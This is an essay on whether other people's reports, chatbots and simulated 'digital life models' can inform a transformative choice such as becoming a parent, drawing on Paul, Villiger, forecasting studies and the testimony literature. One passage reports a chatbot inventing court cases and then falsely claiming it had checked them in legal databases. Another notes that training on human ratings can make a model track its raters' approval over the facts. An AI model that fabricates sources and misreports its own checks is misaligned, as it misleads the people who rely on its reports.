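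Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in Anne changing her mind after learning that parenthood would probably satisfy her own preferences better than she had thought. They suggest that Paul's worry conflates two ways in which a decision can be first-personal. It can rely on imagining the experience from the inside, or it can aim at satisfying one's own desires. Authenticity may require the second, but a person can use other people's reports to work out what would satisfy her own desires. Pettigrew makes a similar point by contrasting the would-be parent with someone who lacks the courage of their own moral convictions and follows the majority's. Parents' reports are evidence of what parenthood would be worth to the chooser, but the majority's views are not evidence of what their follower thinks is right.

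Villiger sides with Paul and argues that values predicted from other people's data are not the chooser's own. But when he supposes that such predictions are accurate, he raises a different problem: whether the present self or the changed self would enjoy the value. He does not explain what would be wrong with relying on other people's data if the predictions were accurate.

Paul's later *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) is more conciliatory. She says that expert advice does solve the problem of missing values in one sense, since it tells people about values they could not discover for themselves. They still don't know what the experience would be like, and she thinks this matters because such choices involve sacrifices. A woman who expects motherhood to set back her career may want to understand what she would gain in exchange, so that the sacrifice makes sense to her. It is reasonable for her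 to want to know what motherhood is like, but this gives her no reason to doubt an estimate of its value.

Paul also observes that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very happy afterwards, and that this is no reason to have one. The prediction of happiness may be entirely accurate, but it does not give the person choosing now a reason to care about the contentment of someone so altered. This part of her objection is about authenticity, and better statistics would not answer it. However, it depends on the experience changing the person's values, so it does not apply to the Mystery Closet, and it applies to parenthood only to the extent that parenthood changes people in a comparable way.

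### The scale problem

The adoption example assumed that the parent who says 10, the parent who says 3, and the chooser all measure value on the same scale. Decision theory does not guarantee this. If someone doubles all their utilities and adds 30 to each, the options keep the same order of expected value, so the new numbers describe the person's preferences just as well as the old ones.

Villiger, drawing on the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, argues that another person's utilities are useless on their own because they may be on a different scale from the chooser's. Similarly, twenty degrees is mild in Celsius but a hard frost in Fahrenheit, and converting between the two scales requires two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. To translate another person's utilities, the chooser must be able to match two of that person's values with two of their own.

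Suppose Anna, a delighted mother, rates her present life at 160, her life before children at 100, and her life during a long spell of back pain at 40. Ben, who has no children, rates his present life at 5 and his life during a similar spell of back pain at −10. If childless life was worth the same to both, and so was life with back pain, then 60 of Anna's points equal 15 of Ben's. Anna gained 60 points by becoming a mother, so the life of a delighted parent would be worth 5 + 15 = 20 on Ben's scale. If they could match only their childless lives, Ben would know that Anna's present life is worth more than 5 on his scale, but not whether it is worth 6 or 600.

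Ben has the same prospects as the would-be parent in the earlier examples, an 80% chance of being delighted and a 20% chance of a misery worth −60. The expected value of having a child is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4, slightly less than the 5 he has now. But if Anna's back pain was worse than his, her 40 might correspond to −15 on his scale. Then three of her points equal one of his, the delighted life is worth 25, and the expected value of having a child rises to 8. Since 8 is more than 5, whether Ben should have a child depends on how Anna's back pain compares with his.

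People make such translations all the time using rough anchors. Villiger says that the anchors needed seem not to exist, but that is true only of exact ones. When a mother tells a friend that her daughter matters more to her than her career ever did, the friend can gauge this by how much her own career matters to her. The friend is assuming that the two women's careers matter to them about equally, which may be wrong. A rough anchor is enough when one option is far better than the other, but not when the decision is as close as Ben's.

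Surveys usually ask for ratings rather than utilities. Villiger considers a scale from 1, "extremely unliked", through 4, "neither unliked nor liked", to 7, "extremely liked". The labels make the numbers much easier to interpret, because they identify a midpoint and readers have some idea of what "liked" means without matching their own values to anyone else's. Given enough ratings and enough information about the people who gave them, someone could predict how much a person with a certain profile would like an experience.

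These gains come with a loss of precision. Averaging ratings treats all the steps between them as equal, so an even chance of a 7 or a 3 comes out as good as a certain 5. But if a 3 is worth −10 to someone, a 5 is worth 10 and a 7 is worth 60, the gamble is worth 25 and the certain 5 only 10. The scale also has a ceiling, so a parent may give a 7 both to an excellent holiday and to raising their daughter. Villiger adds that people may understand the labels differently, and that how much someone likes an experience is only part of its value. He thinks asking people directly about its "value" would not help much because the word is too abstract.

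Ratings can therefore show what share of parents are pleased with parenthood. They are much worse at showing how far those parents' joy outweighs the misery of the rest, and that comparison decides a case like Ben's.

### A stranger's report against one's own forecast

Other people's reports may still be better than imagining the experience and guessing, which is what most people would otherwise do. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) attributes errors in such guesses to imagination being egocentric, neglecting context and representing time poorly. In an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, participants received a prize and then did a tedious task. Other people who knew what the prize was predicted their own feelings badly, perhaps because they imagined getting the prize and forgot about the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted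 theirs accurately.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) compared the two methods in two experiments. In the first, as Time (2009) describes it, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, each woman saw either the man's photograph and a short profile, or only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of a date with him. She predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then rated it afterwards. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors 49% smaller than those based on the photograph and profile. Even so, 84% of the women thought that a profile would better help them predict how much they would enjoy a date with another man.

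In the second experiment, students predicted how they would feel if a peer read a story they had written and assigned them an unflattering personality type. Reading another student's report of receiving that verdict reduced their prediction error by 63% compared with reading descriptions of the possible verdicts. The samples were small, with 25 participants for the speed-dating predictions and 88 for the second experiment, according to the paper's abstract.

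*The surprising power of neighborly advice* also explains when the method should fail. According to an extract from the paper reproduced in a post of the same title (Bownds, 2009), another person's report is the better guide when people differ little from one another and imagine badly, and the worse guide when they differ a lot and imagine well. Suppose two women's ratings of the same man typically differ by 10 points, and a woman's own forecast is typically wrong by 20. She should then rely on the other woman's rating, but if the figures were reversed, she should trust her own forecast. The paper adds that there is no way to know which situation is more typical in everyday life.

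In *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked people, almost all of them students, to predict how happy they would be a year after a diagnosis, and analysed 591 responses. Some respondents read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people who had been living with an unnamed condition for at least a year rated their happiness at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. A third group received both the description and the rating.

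Respondents who had only the patients' rating made the highest predictions, though still below 6.5. Those who had only the description made the lowest, and those who had both were in between. So people use other people's reports but discount them, and more so when they can also picture the illness. Would-be parents can always picture a baby, so they are likely to discount other people's reports too. The study cannot show directly that the discounting was a mistake, because the respondents did not become ill. Walsh and Ayton treated the patients' average as the best available estimate of how happy the respondents would have been.

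A speed date differs greatly from parenthood. It lasts five minutes and is unlikely to change anyone's values. The women in the experiment were all students, and each woman who received a rating was about to meet the man it described. Parenthood lasts for decades and involves a different child each time, and parents disagree widely about how good it is. Gilbert was unsure about marriage, which falls between the two. He told Time that only someone who had already been married to a particular partner could really help another person predict what marriage to that partner would be like. He then doubted even this, because he behaves differently with his second wife than he did with his first, and then laughed that he was probably falling for the bias he studies.

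These differences all make another person's report a less reliable guide to parenthood than to a speed date. But one's own forecast should be less reliable too. If Paul is right that childless people cannot imagine being a parent, their forecasts may be much further off than a student's guess about a five-minute date. The experiments do not show whether reports or forecasts lose more reliability.

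## Language models as collectors of first-person reports

Someone thinking about parenthood can ask a chatbot about the experiences of thousands of strangers, whereas the women in the speed-dating experiment had only one stranger's rating to guide them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models often replace older ways of searching for information. The user then reads what a program has written about parents' accounts, or in imitation of them, instead of the accounts themselves. How good this text is as evidence depends on what the program does with the accounts.

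### Quotation, summary and composite voice

A user might ask a chatbot what the first year with a baby is like for people who had doubts about having one. The chatbot might search the web and quote a woman who described her first year on a parents' forum, with a link to her post. Almost all of the original evidence is still available to the user, who can read the rest of the post, see when she wrote it and what else was going on in her life, and perhaps write to her. But the user cannot see which posts the chatbot passed over.

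The chatbot might instead give a summary that leaves out the individual accounts: "Most parents who had doubts found the first year harder than they expected but are glad they went ahead." The wording may be the same whether the chatbot sorted two hundred posts or produced the sentence from patterns in its training data. If it sorted posts, the summary partly reflects their proportions, and the user can ask to see them. If it relied on training patterns, "most" does not refer to any particular set of parents whose accounts the user could check.

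Or the chatbot might answer in the voice of a composite parent: "I wasn't sure either. I cried every afternoon until about March, and then one morning she laughed at the dog." Real parents may have supplied the crying, the month and the dog, but none of them lived through this particular year. A reader can't tell from the answer how common these experiences are or whether they tend to occur together.

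Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that training on text can pass on the effects of corrections people made in the past, when they checked claims against the facts and revised them. Once training ends, a new fact can change the output only if it reaches the model through something like a search, a measurement or a reader's objection. In his example, a laboratory produces the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a tested instrument, while a language model produces it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same either way, but a different sample would have changed only the laboratory's number. Similarly, new posts by parents can change the answer of a chatbot that searches their forum, but not of one that relies on its training alone.

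Reynolds predicts that training preserves the general patterns of testimony more reliably than particular quotations, names and sources. If so, a chatbot without search should be better at conveying what parents tend to write than at quoting any one of them. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) recounts a well-known example of invented sources, in which a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access.

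Search should help, because it gives the chatbot access to the records themselves, but Reynolds lists several ways it can still fail. The index may be out of date, or the system may retrieve only part of a document or a passage that resembles the question in wording but does not answer it. Reading only part of a document can badly mislead a would-be parent, since a post that begins with six months of misery may end with the writer saying she would do it again.

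### Is the output testimony?

Freiman writes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that accepted theories of testimony commonly reject the idea that a machine can testify. Magnus gives a standard reason. When a student tells him that they are from Vermont, he assumes that the student knows where they are from and is being sincere. On most accounts, knowledge requires belief, and sincerity depends on how a person's words relate to their beliefs. Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they can have neither knowledge nor sincerity.

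*Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots produce first-person sentences because their training data contain so many of them, and that echoing these sentences does not give a chatbot first-person beliefs. Someone who hears another person say "I am angry" recognises that the speaker is angry rather than repeating the sentence. Similarly, a careful listener who passes on a mother's "I was lonely" changes it to "she was lonely". In the composite voice, the "I" remains but no longer refers to the mother.

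Šekrst (2026) observes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that language models asked to write a diary from their own point of view often describe a human lifestyle. She names two conditions, reference and causation, that determine whether such output is evidence for what it describes. She is writing about models' reports on their own minds, but the conditions are useful here too. When a mother writes that she was lonely, "I" refers to her, and her loneliness is part of the reason she wrote it. In the composite voice, "I" doesn't refer to anyone who was lonely, even if many people's loneliness is part of the reason the words are in the training data.

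Some philosophers are more willing to treat chatbots as speakers. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Peter Graham examined an argument by Cappelen and Dever that chatbots such as Claude have minds and perform full speech acts. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues from how people treat chatbots in practice. We check whether a thermometer is accurate, but we challenge human informants, accept their retractions and get frustrated by their evasive answers. The paper holds that treating a chatbot as we treat these informants carries commitments. Almotahari (2025), however, denies that language models are cooperative partners in conversation. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues that cooperative speakers respect one another and that we do not owe models that respect.

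This dispute matters less to would-be parents than it may seem, because they need testimony from real parents. The practical question is whether a chatbot relays that testimony accurately.

Such testimony is hard to assess because the experience may have impaired the judgement of the person reporting it. In *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021), Paul argues that a commitment to truth requires openness to evidence against one's beliefs, and that this requirement becomes paradoxical when a transformative change might corrupt one's mind. She uses the paradox to explain one kind of standoff between religious believers and sceptics. A convert can speak about faith from experience that the sceptic lacks, but the sceptic may suspect that the conversion damaged the convert's judgement. Collecting ten thousand converts' reports would not remove this suspicion, because it applies to all of them. A chatbot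 could do somewhat better by also collecting reports from people who later lost their faith.

### Passing on what the messenger does not know

A messenger can be useful without understanding the message. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel describe Rupert, who has laryngitis and gets his eight-year-old son to phone the internet provider about a faulty connection. The boy repeats the instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the problem. The case seems to challenge philosophers who hold that speakers can pass on only what they themselves know, but they can reply that the boy is relaying someone else's words, as an answering machine would, rather than testifying. A chatbot that quotes a person does something similar, and its quotations are useful as long as it copies the words accurately and attributes them to the right person.

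Writing a summary is more like teaching, since it involves selecting, rewording and explaining. Carter and Nickel discuss the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. She consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children seem to come to know this, although Stella does not believe it and therefore does not know it. If so, a summary might also give its readers knowledge even if the program that wrote it has no beliefs.

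Philosophers disagree about why the children know. Faulkner says Stella passes on what other people in the chain know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* point out, the biologists who wrote her books presumably know that humans evolved. Lackey says the children know because Stella's words are reliable. On either account, a user could learn from a chatbot that a certain mother was lonely that winter, because the mother knew it and the chatbot may have reported it reliably.

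The two explanations give different results for a claim such as "80 of these 100 parents are pleased". Each parent knew only their own case, so nobody in the chain knew the total until the chatbot counted. In Villiger's terms for AI assistance in general, the chatbot has generated new information as well as finding existing information. If knowledge must come from someone earlier in the chain, the user cannot learn the total through testimony.

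Carter and Nickel describe a case that suggests otherwise. A devout physicist observes a particle whose existence conflicts with a tenet of his religion. Two equally devout colleagues repeat the experiment and approve his paper, and Stella teaches the result. None of the four believes the particle exists, yet Stella's students seem to learn that it does. If they do, knowledge can come from a sound procedure even when nobody earlier in the chain had it. Counting ratings is a much simpler procedure, and the user should judge the total as they would a thermometer reading, by how accurate the instrument is.

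The composite voice does worse on both explanations. Edward Mark's proposal at the UC Irvine conference, which treats a language model's output as an indirect report of what some speaker would say, helps explain why. A user is justified in believing the output if the speaker is an authority on the subject, the speaker has asserted the claim, the model reliably reports what the speaker asserted, and the user has good grounds for thinking so. Parents are authorities on their own first year, so a good quotation can meet all four conditions. The composite fails the second, because no parent ever asserted that she cried until March and then heard her daughter laugh at the dog. The user might still learn from it that new parents often cry, but a plain sentence would convey that more safely.

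### Grounds for believing it

Philosophers also disagree about whether people need a reason to believe what others tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing nothing about the stranger. One defence of this trust, which goes back to Thomas Reid, is that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth. This defence does not obviously extend to programs, so someone who relies on a chatbot needs a positive reason to believe it.

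Magnus considers five ways people usually judge claims they find online, and argues that none works well for chatbots. A chatbot lacks the authority of an established source. It can write in an expert's style without an expert's knowledge. Readers can dismiss obviously implausible claims, but plausible ones may also be false. Good answers on a familiar topic do not guarantee good answers on the next one. ChatGPT 3.5 could give a decent account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then get a closely related thesis badly wrong. Finally, asking several chatbots is little better than asking one.

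The point about style is especially worrying for personal accounts, because an odd or unflattering detail can make a stranger's story seem honest, and a language model can supply as many such details as the user likes.

Magnus's deeper complaint is that a chatbot models only discourse, not the world it describes. This matters less here than in medicine or physics, because what parents write about parenthood is itself discourse, and a model of discourse might represent it well. The model is a much less certain guide to how parenthood goes for parents who have written nothing. Magnus's examples also come from chatbots that could not look things up. If a chatbot can link to the original posts, a user can apply the ordinary tests to the parents who wrote them.

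### What a collector can add

A chatbot can draw on many more accounts than a person would read. If some complication affects one family in 500, a person who reads 20 accounts has about a 4% chance of coming across it, whereas 5,000 accounts would contain about ten cases. Villiger notes that a selection of sources can be enough for a rational choice when looking further would not be worth the effort.

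The accounts may also be franker than what people say to a friend. Tori Cotton argued at the UC Irvine conference that chatbots' output often reflects how people speak when they are not managing how others see them, because the training data include spontaneous personal disclosures. For example, a mother may admit regret on an anonymous forum that she would not mention at a baby shower.

A user can also ask for accounts by people like themselves, such as single 38-year-old women whose mothers live nearby. But it can be hard to know which similarities matter, as it is for Pettigrew's would-be adopter. A search system may match the user's wording instead of their circumstances. Someone who types "I'm terrified of losing myself" may get posts containing that phrase, many by people who felt they had lost themselves. A calmer question from the same person might have returned accounts by happier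 parents.

A chatbot user, unlike a reader of a book, can ask follow-up questions, such as which of the unhappy parents had help at home or whether things improved once the child started school. The answers can come only from what the parents wrote. If none of them mentioned help at home, an honest answer is that they did not mention it. A composite voice can answer such a question anyway, because it is not tied to any record.

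A chatbot could also ask about the user's past and point out memories that resemble what the parents describe, which could help the user towards what Cath calls silver knowledge. Villiger describes a similar benefit, in which talking with an AI prompts people to reflect and reach their own insights. Few strangers on a forum would spend an evening going through someone's life for useful comparisons, so this may be the hardest benefit to get any other way.

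### Models that speak for a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested composite voices directly in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They told language models to speak as a person with a given identity living in America, and compared the output with answers from 3,200 human participants. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. One of its nine questions had the form "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?", which is close to what a would-be parent wants to ask. Others were about political opinions or whether a message was offensive. They collected 100 answers per identity from each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B.

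Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers the models' answers resembled more. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question of what it is like to have that identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the figures were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword something positively.

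One answer about immigration, supposedly from a person with impaired vision, began by admitting that the speaker could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Few sighted people have observed them either, so the admission reads like a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would be thinking about.

Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity, and when a text does name an identity, the author may well be an outsider. White people, for instance, seldom mention being White. If this is right, models should portray parents fairly well, because parents often write about being parents. They should do worse with people who are mostly described by others, which could include some people who have fled a war.

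All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. When the models were prompted to answer as non-binary people, their responses often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while one human participant used both "he" and "they" and found the matter complicated. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, did not solve the problem. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Prompting with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" often made answers more like those of group members, but differences remained.

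Wang and colleagues ran these models in mid-2023, so their figures should not be applied to current ones. They expect the problems to persist because training rewards a model for producing likely text. This argument is weaker than it looks for flattening, because a model predicts text best when it gives every continuation its true probability. If a fifth of accounts are miserable, an ideal predictor would produce miserable accounts a fifth of the time. Later training on people's ratings of answers may be a bigger cause of flattening, and Wang and colleagues suspect something like this in the GPT models. Reynolds adds that such training can make a model track its raters' approval very accurately, which is different from tracking the facts. Developers can change this later training, but they have less control over who writes about whom, so misportrayal may be harder to remove.

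The study tested imitation and did not test whether models can find and summarise real accounts. Wang and colleagues consider imitation most objectionable for questions about what it is like to belong to a group, because membership is what qualifies someone to answer. They object less to using models to supplement human participants, for example in a pilot study.

### Reporting a divided group honestly

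Suppose 100 people rate an experience from 0 to 10. Eighty of them give it an 8 and twenty give it a 0, so the mean is:

(80 × 8 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 6.4

None of the 100 people gave a rating near 6.4, so a reader who saw only the mean would probably picture a fairly pleasant experience that nobody had. The median is 8, which gives no indication that a fifth of the group was unhappy. A composite voice that blends the accounts would describe the same nonexistent experience as the mean. A voice that imitates one randomly chosen member of the group has an 80% chance of imitating someone happy, in which case the user would get no sign that anyone was miserable.

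Now suppose that 20 of the 100 had serious doubts beforehand, and that ten of these gave an 8 and ten gave a 0. Among the other 80, only ten gave a 0. A user with serious doubts should pay more attention to the one-in-two rate of 0s among the doubters than to the one-in-five rate for the whole group. But with only 20 people in the sample, the share of doubters in general who are unhappy could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

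The 100 people are also those who chose to write. Wang and colleagues point out that training data are unlikely to represent the 37% of the world's population who have never used the internet, or cultures that value oral traditions over written ones. Even among people who are online, the happy and the unhappy may post at different rates. If 4% of happy people post and 1% of unhappy people do, the 80 happy posts and the 20 unhappy posts each represent 2,000 people, so half of those who had the experience were unhappy. If the rates are reversed, the posts represent 8,000 happy people and 500 unhappy ones, so only about 6% were unhappy. Even a million posts would not show which is true if the posting rates stayed the same.

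An honest summary of these ratings might read:

> Of 100 people who posted about this on two forums, 80 rated it 8 out of 10 and 20 rated it 0. Twenty of the 100 had serious doubts, as you said you do. Ten of them rated it 8 and ten rated it 0, but twenty people are too few to give you reliable odds. People who post may be happier or unhappier than people who don't, and I have no figures on that. Here are links to five accounts from each group, including three by unhappy people who had doubts like yours.

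The links to the unhappy accounts are probably the most useful part. If most of the unhappy parents had no help with the baby but the user's mother lives next door, the user has some reason to expect better odds than one in two.

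## Simulating one person's possible lives

A program with enough information about the user could make many adjustments of this kind at once. The idea for such a program comes from hospital ethics, where relatives and doctors often have to work out what a patient would want when the patient can no longer tell them.

### From hospital patients to would-be parents

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. The usual standard is that relatives should choose as the patient would have chosen. But in research the paper cites, relatives guessed the patient's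 choice only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) proposed that clinicians enter a patient's characteristics and circumstances into a database and receive a prediction based on what similar patients want. Relatives might find it useful to learn, for example, that 90% of people like the patient would want a breathing tube. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014 and called their version the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, then use a statistical model to link their answers to traits such as age, education and religion.

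Critics objected that even an accurate predictor of this sort would fail to respect S as an individual, because its evidence is about other people. Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. Developers would further train (fine-tune) an existing language model on S's emails, posts and medical records. They could add her relatives' recollections and any questionnaires about treatment she had filled in. A P4 might show that S would probably have wanted artificial feeding even if a survey-based predictor showed that most women like her would refuse it. Earp and colleagues argue that, with enough material about S, the prediction could hold for her even if she resembled no one else.

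The P4 is meant to recover the attitudes S had before her heart stopped that bear on her treatment. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, adds that it should recover her deeper values and not simply the choice she would have made. If a morbid fear of needles once kept a patient from agreeing to an infusion, for instance, that is not a good enough reason to withhold it now. A would-be parent also has attitudes to parenthood, but usually knows them already. They want to know what parenthood would be worth to them once they were living it, and their emails cannot contain a record of that.

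### What a digital life model would do

*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to people deciding whether to have a child, change career or emigrate. The paper describes three parts of a digital life model, but it offers no technical blueprint, and nobody has built such a model.

One approach is an AI SIM of the user. Register and colleagues cite studies in which such models predicted people's survey answers fairly well. However, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports a test in which they were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona.

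Another part is a world model, which represents the user's surroundings. It would combine general findings, such as how people's values tend to change after certain experiences, with the user's own circumstances. Someone considering parenthood might enter their living situation, the state of their relationship, nearby childcare and their realistic career options.

A forecasting program would then run the AI SIM through the world model many times. In one run, the simulated user might have a baby who sleeps badly, come to care less about promotion and move to part-time work. The program would update the AI SIM's values after the baby arrived and the household's income after the job change, and both updates would affect what happened next. In another run, the baby might sleep well, or the user's partner might lose a job. Register and colleagues compare this to LifePaths, a Canadian program that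 simulates thousands of invented people to help policymakers forecast outcomes for a population. A digital life model would instead simulate one person's life, perhaps hundreds of times.

The program would group similar runs into a small number of life paths, so the user would not receive hundreds of biographies. Each path would come with a range of likelihoods and a narrative in the voice of the future self who lives that life, describing how it feels and how that self judges it. The program would also explain how each path relates to what the user values now.

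To see how this could feed into a decision, imagine that 400 runs fall into three groups. In 220 of them (55%) parenthood is worth 20 to the simulated user, in 120 (30%) it is worth 8, and in 60 (15%) it is worth −30. The expected value of having a child is then:

0.55 × 20 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.15 × (−30) = 8.9

If the childless life is worth 5, the user should have the child. But an outcome that occurs in 15% of runs may not have a 15% chance of happening. If the true chance of the bad outcome were 30% and the true chance of the best outcome were 40%, the expected value would be 1.4 and the user should stay childless. Running the program 4,000 times would make the percentages steadier but no more accurate, because every run relies on the same assumptions about the user and parenthood.

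### The case that it would help

Register and colleagues think that to make a well-informed choice, a person needs to know how each outcome fits their current values, how likely it is, and how their future self would judge it. Statistics, other people's testimony and imagination all supply some of this information. They argue that a digital life model could do better in three ways.

A simulation could be more specific than figures for new parents in general, because it would start from the user's own history and commitments and adjust the likelihoods to fit them. This should make the choice more rational.

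The second advantage is authenticity. Register and colleagues follow Paul in holding that an authentic chooser acts on reasons whose significance they can grasp from their own point of view. Reports about other people are in the third person, whereas a digital life model could produce an account by the user's possible future self. Register and colleagues admit that this simulated account would not fully meet Paul's standard, but they think it would come closer than any existing source.

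Writing the account in the first person does not seem to bring the reader much closer to the experience. "I was lonely that winter" gives a childless reader no more idea of the loneliness than "she was lonely that winter", and both convey what Cath calls bronze knowledge. Register and colleagues also make a more promising suggestion, that the program could draw analogies with combinations of the user's own past experiences. These analogies could lead the user to silver knowledge, and they would work just as well in the third person.

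Finally, the paper argues that a digital life model could help people judge whether they would welcome the change in their values. Someone thinking of joining a cult may correctly predict that they would love cult life and still have good reason to refuse, because they now reject the values that would make them love it. A person with severe depression that other treatments have not relieved might reasonably accept a carefully supervised psychedelic experience, even though it could change them too. Register and colleagues suggest asking whether the new values would be a legitimate development of who the person already is or a break with it. A vivid account of life with those values could help someone answer, though it could not settle how much weight future values deserve.

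The authors concede several limitations. The models might never learn to predict how values change, and even rich descriptions might not capture how an experience feels. Small events can change the course of a life, and some causes, such as a latent tendency to schizophrenia, may be impossible to detect in the data. People can also shape their own response to events. Training data tend to reflect conventional lives, with career advancement, financial security and a traditional family. When someone uses the tool to decide whether to have a child, this bias could make the conventional choice look better than it is for them.

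Register and colleagues are wary of using digital life models to choose a partner, because two people with their own values jointly produce the outcome. They have more confidence in forecasts about relocating or changing career, which depend more on the user's own choices, and they recommend starting with careers and education. They list parenthood among their standard cases because there is plenty of data about parents. But parenthood also depends on the child and usually on a second parent, so Register and colleagues' reasoning about choosing a partner applies to it too.

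### Villiger's dilemma

Five months before that paper appeared, Villiger had argued that no system of this kind could make transformative choices rational. His main target is the P4, but the argument applies equally to digital life models. It does not depend on the faults of present technology. He assumes that the AI is free of bias and draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, and that its users can judge roughly how accurate those conclusions are. Applied to parenthood, the argument runs as follows:

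1. Data about a childless person do not show by themselves what parenthood would be worth to that person.
2. To predict this value, the AI must add a generalisation that links the data to it.
3. The generalisation must come either from other people's lives or from the user's own past.
4. If it comes from the lives of people who became parents, the predicted value concerns parenthood, but it is those people's value and not the user's own.
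5. If it comes from the user's own past, the values are the user's own but concern something else, because nothing in that past is roughly equivalent to becoming a parent.
6. Therefore, no prediction can reveal the user's own value for parenthood.

Suppose the AI has a record of how often a woman watches videos of babies. To predict from this record how much she would value parenthood, the AI needs a rule such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they value parenthood", and it can learn that rule only from people who watched the videos and then had children. Villiger concludes that the woman's data have merely placed her in a narrower reference class. The prediction is personalised in that it uses her data, but it is still based on how much people like her have valued parenthood.

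Some rules need evidence from only one person's life. If someone has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, we can predict that they will do so again. But a childless person has no record of choosing parenthood and finding out how it went. Villiger considers a broader rule, that the more warmly a person writes about an option, the more they turn out to value it. He sees no reason to trust this rule for parenthood. If people cannot know what parenthood would be worth to them, the warmth of their messages about it should not be a good guide either. And if the woman's messages and the experience of similar parents supported different choices, she would have no obvious way to decide between them.

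*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a related dilemma about hospital patients. In its invented example, a patient named Alice once wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, with severe brain damage, and attached to a machine. A P4 could use this message to predict that Alice would refuse life support, but her family would do better to read the message itself and see when she wrote it and to whom. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 would rely on patterns in its general training data, and its prediction might still be worded in her style.

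Other critics had already raised the worry that a model might fall back on general patterns. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly fine-tuning outweighs a model's earlier training, and that only experiments can show how well this works. That is a fair answer when the patient has left relevant material. It does not help a would-be parent, because giving more weight to her messages cannot add an experience she has not had. Villiger is therefore right to reject the claim that a well-trained model need not rely on the user's resemblance to other people in the case of parenthood.

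### Does the dilemma prove too much?

A woman who makes her own forecast without AI also has to generalise. She may reason that people who enjoy looking after their nephews, as she does, usually enjoy being parents, which is a rule about other people. Or she may reason that she has always become fond of anyone she has looked after, which is a rule about herself but not about parenthood. Earp and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. They argue that relatives also rely on limited memories of what a patient said and did, and that demanding certainty would rule out every method of deciding.

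Villiger could accept this, because he thinks the unaided chooser cannot choose rationally either, and he concludes that AI does not change the situation. But then the dilemma adds little to Paul's original argument. The dilemma depends on the assumption that values for other things cannot support a reasonable estimate of the value of parenthood, which Cath and Dougherty and colleagues deny.

The claim that nothing in a person's past is roughly equivalent also seems too strong. Falling in love and moving to a new country are standard examples of transformative experiences, and many people have done both before they think about children. Suppose a woman used her diary to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how satisfied she would be a year after each of four big changes. She expected 3, 4, 2 and 5, and a year after each change she recorded 6, 6, 5 and 7. She was too pessimistic by 2.5 points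 on average. If she now expects 4 from parenthood, she has some reason to raise her forecast to about 6.5. She would be generalising from experiences in her own life that were new to her at the time. Four cases, none involving a child, are weak evidence, but Villiger's argument requires them to be no evidence at all.

A prediction can also combine the two sources. Other parents can report what parenthood usually brings, such as far fewer free evenings, and the woman's past choices can show how much such changes would matter to her. If she once turned down a better-paid job to keep her evenings free, she would probably mind losing them more than most people do. Losing them is part of what parenthood would be for her, so the value she places on them is not a value for "something else".

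This works only for the familiar parts of parenthood. Her past choices don't show what she would feel for her own child, and having the child might change how much she cares about her evenings. For both, the AI must go back to evidence from other parents. So the dilemma is strongest where parenthood would be newest to her and change her most, which on Paul's view are the parts that matter most.
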